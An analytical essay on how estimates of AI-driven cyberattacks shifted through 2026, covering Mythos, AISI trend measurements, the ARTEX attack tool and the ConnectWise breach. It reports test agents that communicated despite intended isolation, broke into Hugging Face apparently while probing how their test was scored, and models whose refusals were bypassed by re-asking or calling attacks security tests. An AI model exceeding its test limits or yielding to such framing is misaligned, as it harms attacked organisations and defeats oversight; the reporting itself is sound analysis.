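But other set-ups worked better. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reviewed code in chunks. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Semgrep's test had also included Opus 4.6, so the set-up probably mattered a great deal. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, a follow-up to Fort's test, small models found the FreeBSD flaw by working through the code systematically, without hand-picked extracts.

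All these testers knew that a flaw existed and roughly where it was. Mythos had found the flaws without that information, which is harder. The replications are good evidence that public models can do part of the work, but weaker evidence that they would have found the same flaws without being told where to look.

If public models can find the same flaws as Mythos, Anthropic overstated how unusual Mythos was, but the threat is more immediate because attackers already have those models. Vidoc Security drew this conclusion and told defenders to prepare. Sceptics could answer that if attackers had been able to find such flaws for months and had done little with them, finding flaws was probably not what held attackers back.

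Tests on whole programs gave very different results. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in cURL, a data transfer tool used in a vast number of products. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, thought the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already searched cURL, and AISLE alone had found five flaws, so Mythos had fewer left to find. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the security reports cURL received had changed from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" in about March. The change came before the Mythos announcement, which supports the view that other models were already useful.

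Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A developer's decision to fix a flaw is better evidence than a model's own rating. The comparison between the models is less certain, because Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly with Mythos, but it had also already fixed some of the easier flaws using Opus 4.6. A browser is also far larger than cURL and gives attackers many more places to attack.

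Other tests that involved reading code also favoured Mythos. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos scored 83 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent. The security company XBOW called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of attacks on websites. Mythos also solved every puzzle Anthropic gave it from Cybench, an older test. The perfect score shows that the test had become too easy to measure how large the improvement was.

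### What governments and banks did

In the weeks after the announcement, officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger. By early May the White House was considering rules on how developers could release new models after safety tests. On 12 May Reuters reported that technicians at large and small banks were fixing scores of weaknesses. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but other parts of the US government were asking for access to Mythos. In Britain, AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control who can use their systems and keep thorough logs.

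Most of these steps made sense under a wide range of estimates of the danger. Repairing a real weakness makes a bank safer whether Mythos, another model or a person would have found it, although it takes technicians away from other work. Release rules would be more expensive and harder to reverse, so the decision to adopt them depends more on the size of the danger.

There was also evidence of real danger. On 11 May Google announced that it had detected a major criminal group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Vicens described this as the first such case and did not attribute it to Mythos.

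### The verdict of 20 May

Vicens reported on 20 May that the early fears about Mythos were looking overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world use. Semgrep's test had supported Anthropic's account of how hard the flaws were to find, so he was objecting to predicting attacks from the model's skill at finding them.

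A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had already been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with". The hard part was confirming the flaws, deciding which mattered most and repairing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who now works for the security company Halcyon, said that most threats still did not involve AI and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour without it. Mythos also needed a lot of computing power, which limited who could use it.

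The shortage of people to repair flaws is a weak reason for reassurance. It limits how much defenders gain from Mythos, but attackers do not have to repair anything, and a known flaw stays open until someone fixes it. Anthropic estimated on 22 May that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to software maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so more repairs were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Attackers also have to sort through flaws, though they may need to find only one they can use.

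Kaiser's point is stronger. If criminals already break into most of their targets with stolen passwords and old flaws, a supply of new flaws adds less than the Mythos announcement suggested. New flaws may matter more against well-run organisations, where those methods do not work.

The lack of a wave of attacks in the first month was weak evidence against the original estimate, because Anthropic had kept the model away from almost everyone who might misuse it. As with Y2K, the precaution makes that estimate harder to judge. The people Vicens interviewed were describing the immediate threat, and he warned that the limits on computing and infrastructure were unlikely to last. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the industry to overcome them "pretty quickly".

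### What a careful reader could have concluded

The evidence available by 20 May, before the larger review of severity ratings and Anthropic's report on the new exploit benchmarks came out, was enough to conclude that Mythos was a real advance in finding and exploiting flaws. It was also enough to conclude that a similar model in criminal hands would make attacks on poorly defended networks cheaper. It was unclear how far Mythos was ahead of the best public models when experts used them. Nobody had shown that a novice could use it to break into a well-defended bank, or tested this closely enough to rule it out.

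For a hospital planning its defenses, the timing of the threat mattered as much as its size. Criminal gangs could not normally get Mythos in May, so the model gave the hospital little reason to raise its estimate of the threat for that summer. The estimate for the following year depended on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its use by ordinary attackers. Anthropic wrote two days later that it expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

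Suppose the hospital needs nine months to replace its oldest systems, and attackers are equally likely to get such models at any time in Anthropic's range. If the hospital starts immediately, it has an even chance of finishing before attackers get the models. If it waits three months to see whether the attacks come, it has almost no chance of finishing in time.

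## How estimates of AI cyberattacks were revised in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found twice within six months that AI was getting better at hacking faster than it had estimated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

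Shortening the assumed doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months roughly doubles a planner's forecast for a year ahead. Growth over the year is 2.8-fold at the first rate (2^(12/8)) and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes, which would grow in a year to 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

AISI could tell that the two new models were above the trend, but not by how much. Its test had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, to compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length. The earlier trend was more robust, since the 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

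AISI did not say whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump. That was sensible, because people who have just underestimated something are tempted to overestimate it next time, as Team B did with Soviet bombers. The trend also covers only the first step from a model to an attack, because the tasks were self-contained exercises.

### What a quiet month is worth

In May some security specialists thought the alarm over Mythos was overstated, and no wave of AI-driven attacks had come. The sooner attacks would come if the danger were real, the more a quiet month should lower the estimated probability of a wave. Let p be the probability, as estimated before the quiet month, that a serious wave is coming, and let q be the chance of a quiet month if one is. If the month is certain to be quiet when no wave is coming, the new probability is pq / (pq + 1 − p).

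Suppose a hospital manager starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the danger is real, and assumes that the first month will certainly be quiet if it isn't. If criminals would need months to get a capable model and build tools around it, a quiet first month is 90 per cent likely even when the danger is real. After such a month, her estimate falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47 per cent. If criminals could attack almost at once, a quiet month is only 20 per cent likely when the danger is real, and her estimate falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17 per cent.

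The longer a period without a wave of AI cyberattacks lasts, the stronger the evidence that no wave is coming. The table is based on the assumption that a wave, if one is coming, is equally likely to start in any of the next ten months.

| Quiet months so far | Chance of this much quiet if a wave is coming | Probability that a wave is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
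| 8 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The manager has to choose the ten months in advance, because if she postpones the expected date after every month that passes without incident, she will never have to lower her estimate.

### How far open-weight models trailed

Criminals could not normally get Mythos, so when to expect attacks using similar capabilities depended on the diffusion lag, the time those capabilities would take to reach models criminals could get. In July, AISI measured part of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5,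 released the previous November.

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so the same gap would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against this inference because no open-weight model had yet matched a jump as large as the one in April. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-July, did not match it either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

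A model's price could matter as much as its skill. At advertised prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro got less far through the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

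The diffusion lag is longer than the open-weight gap because someone still has to build a tool around the model, and criminals have to learn about the tool and use it. But a criminal who can trick a closed model into helping doesn't need to wait for an open-weight one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It had been running them in a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

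The attack on Hugging Face was much stronger evidence that agents could break into a real company than a test on a simulated network would have been. It was weaker evidence about the threat from criminals, who would have had to get similar models, run hundreds of copies and want to attack that target. It also revealed a danger that the hospital's five-link chain leaves out. The chain starts with a gang that wants to do harm, but nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face.

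Several specialists thought people were reading too much into such incidents. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the break-ins seriously but rejected the argument that AI will be able to hack everything, and will therefore control everything and kill us all. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said Anthropic's best models had no chance of copying themselves onto other people's computers, because they need what are in effect supercomputers.

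In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape the police. The objection is fair, because each of those steps needs its own probability. But the period Amodei named does not end until September 2027, so the forecast has not yet failed. Tait's point does not apply to attackers who pay to use a model on someone else's computers, as many were doing by September.

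### ARTEX

ARTEX is a program that uses a language model to carry out most of a cyberattack. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published it for free in July 2026 and said it was for security teams testing their own networks. The user connects ARTEX to an outside model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX then divides the work among several agents, which scan the target, look for weak points, break in and copy data.

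The FBI notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. The developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remained in circulation. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

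iAfrica describes several of the campaigns. One attacker used ARTEX and Claude against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, in which the suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million records. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. Amazon found a group that stole access to AI models and used it to pay for the search for more stolen access, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

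The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. They were cheap and capable enough, and their responses showed no objection when attackers described the work as a security test.

Anthropic was right that large AI-driven attacks might become more likely in 2026, but keeping Mythos from criminals could not prevent attacks that used DeepSeek. The attacks relied much less on new discoveries than people alarmed by Mythos had expected. Many of the weaknesses the FBI listed were familiar, such as leaked passwords, weak administrator accounts and old systems that nobody was monitoring.

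The sceptics of May were also only partly right. Those who said that the software around a model mattered more than the model, or that criminals did not need new flaws, were largely right. Those who were reassured by how much computing power Mythos needed focused on the wrong model, because ordinary attackers were using the Flash models. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. If the Flash models are similar to V4-Pro, ordinary attackers were using that level of skill about nine months after it first appeared, and if they are weaker, the lag was longer.

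Attackers mostly lacked a model as good as Mythos, so this evidence doesn't show that such a model would help criminals only a little. When a better open-weight model appears, attackers can also adopt it faster because they can connect it to ARTEX, a tool they already know how to use.

### How 2,250 attempts became 2,250 break-ins

The FBI's notice at first overstated the results of an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software to the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup program had permission to read and change data in each customer's Microsoft 365 account, known as a tenant. In October attackers obtained a credential that worked in every tenant where the program had this permission.

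Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack on 21 October to Storm-0940, a group it links to China. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quoted Microsoft's researchers as saying that the group used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". "Reach" could mean that the attackers got in or only that they tried. Microsoft had said that most attempts failed, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) pointed out that by the next morning a headline was claiming that a Chinese AI agent had "hacked" all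 2,250.

Three weeks later, the FBI's notice still said that the attack had "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". On 17 November, an FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* referred instead to "attempted authentication". The notice's text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published two days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins".

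The security company Huntress, which monitors many small businesses, published lower counts. The table sets them beside Microsoft's figure.

| Tenants | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Tenants the attackers tried to sign in to, according to Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress had found suspicious sign-in activity by 19 October |
| Over 300 | Tenants in that group where a sign-in succeeded |
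| At least 162 | Tenants where Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by 16 October |

The figure of 162 is a minimum, because Huntress sees only some of the affected companies. The FBI's first wording could therefore have overstated the break-ins by at most a factor of about 14. Microsoft's remark does not set a useful upper limit, because the attackers could try each tenant many times, so most attempts might fail even if many tenants were eventually breached.

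The figure of 300 is uncertain for another reason. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes Huntress as linking those sign-ins to the attackers' internet address, but Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) says Huntress had not established that the same operator was behind them. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* nevertheless reports that hackers had compromised over 300 organisations.

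A successful sign-in was serious because it gave the attackers access to a company's email and files. Huntress found no sign that they had read any in the one tenant it had examined in detail, but Microsoft does not record every kind of reading.

The notice also gave a misleading impression of how fast the attackers were and how intelligent their AI agents were. It warned that some attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours, but IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* noted that this described the fastest cases, not the average. The notice also called ARTEX's agents "super intelligence (SI) agents", although most of them seem to have run on cheap models well below the frontier. In the ConnectWise case, a person was still involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the evidence as consistent with an AI agent, but also as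 "scripted tooling, steered by an operator".

### The November outages

The FBI published its notice during a week of failures in American computer systems. Microsoft 365 failed on Thursday 12 November, and a fault stopped flights across the country for hours on Friday. Customers of several large banks had trouble on Monday, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost some internal systems on Tuesday. The FBI's Dallas office shared the notice in a social media post that received more than 5 million views, and many people suspected that AI had caused the failures.

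*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of this. The flight stoppage came from faulty networking equipment, Microsoft blamed a technical fault, and the NSA said its trouble occurred during scheduled maintenance. Officials had not linked any of the outages to a cyberattack. Hackers did put malicious code on the websites of at least 178 organisations that Monday, which probably made the wider suspicion more believable. Some causes were still unknown on 17 November, so it was reasonable to ask for an investigation, but not to treat the timing as proof.

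The Cato Institute instead attributed the trouble at the banks and the NSA to a rapid series of repairs for serious flaws that AI had discovered. The NSA had confirmed only the maintenance, and Cato, which opposes heavy regulation of AI, had an interest in making AI look helpful. Its explanation is still plausible. In October AI tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, and many sites went offline while their owners fixed it.

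If Cato is right, AI contributed to the outages by giving defenders more repairs than they could safely make at once. Losses from such outages should be counted in C, the cost of a precaution. A bank that repairs a flaw overnight without testing the repair may do itself more harm than an attack would have, and the attack might never have happened. Rushing may still be worthwhile if attackers can exploit the flaw within hours.

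### Whether AI makes attacks worse

Two days before the FBI's notice, Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint told a conference in Dublin that AI had not significantly changed the threat, and had often made attacks less effective. According to Infosecurity Magazine, she called the claim that AI makes attackers better, faster and stronger "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint often found AI-written malware that did not work. The email fraud group TA4903 wrote convincing messages before it adopted AI, but afterwards they often did not match their subject lines, and some were blank. In August, attackers used AI to write a program that combined three browser flaws, but the program was so faulty and noisy that defenders could easily spot it.

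These real cases show that not everyone with a chatbot becomes an expert. They may not be typical, because clumsy AI work is the easiest kind to recognise. If a fraudster uses AI to write a good email, it looks like a good email written by a person.

The harm from attacks can also grow while their average success rate falls. Suppose a gang working by hand attacks 20 organisations a month and gets into four of them. With AI, it attacks 200 and gets into nine. Its success rate has fallen from 20 per cent to 4.5 per cent, about the known rate for Vapor Panda, but it has more than twice as many victims. Only the five additional victims are attributable to AI.

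The FBI accepted that ARTEX sets off many alarms, but pointed out that its attacks finish so quickly that defenders have little time to respond. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that helps manage Microsoft 365, as saying that this speed had removed "any margin of error" for firms that neglect the basics. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, thought that attackers had moved from experimenting with tools like ARTEX to using them in sustained operations with very little human involvement.

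Larson and her critics agree on more than their language suggests. She accepts that AI makes attacks faster and helps attackers exploit weaknesses defenders have long known about, which is most of what the FBI described. Her conclusion that "defense is going to remain the same" is right about which protections work, but less convincing about how quickly defenders need to apply them. A hospital that used to install an important update within a month may now need to do it within days, which could require more staff.

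### What defenders changed

ConnectWise responded on 17 October by disabling seven of the identities its programs used to enter customers' accounts. It also suspended Cloud Backup and two related services. It restored Cloud Backup in stages, with added security controls, and finished on 28 October, according to Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*. The shutdown stopped new sign-ins with the stolen credential, but it left customers without new backups, and for at least part of that time they could not restore old ones, so a ransomware attack on one of them that week would have done more damage than usual. The shutdown also could not remove any access the attackers had already created inside customers' accounts, so each customer had to search for it.

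The FBI recommended that organisations list every system they expose to the internet, restrict administrator access, and watch for sudden changes to accounts and permissions. These measures also work against human attackers. IBTimes Australia reported that the South Korean institutions that ARTEX users robbed lacked multifactor authentication, a second sign-in check such as a code sent to a phone. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) advised companies to arrange emergency help in advance, because specialist firms may be too busy during a surge of attacks.

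Some responses were harder to justify on this evidence. In November, United Airlines announced that it would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. The block stops customers from using a program to book their flights, but an attacker using ARTEX has many ways to break in that don't involve the booking page.

New tests and attacks were still adding to the evidence at the end of November. In a Dutch government laboratory, ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The test shows how cheap it has become to attack a neglected system, but it is weak evidence about systems with current updates. Two academics interviewed by the news agency EFE expected more attacks in the short term because many companies have not repaired old flaws. One of them, Raveesh Mayya of New York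 University, thought that companies would be much safer in the longer run if they invested now, according to ABC Color's *ARTEX, la herramienta de IA que automatiza los ciberataques* (2026).

By December, the manager whose estimate was 50 per cent in May had good reason to raise it for attacks by cheap models on poorly maintained systems. She had much less evidence about models as capable as Mythos. The period in which Anthropic had expected such models to become widely available had only just begun. If her hospital had started its nine-month replacement of old systems in May, it would finish in February 2027.
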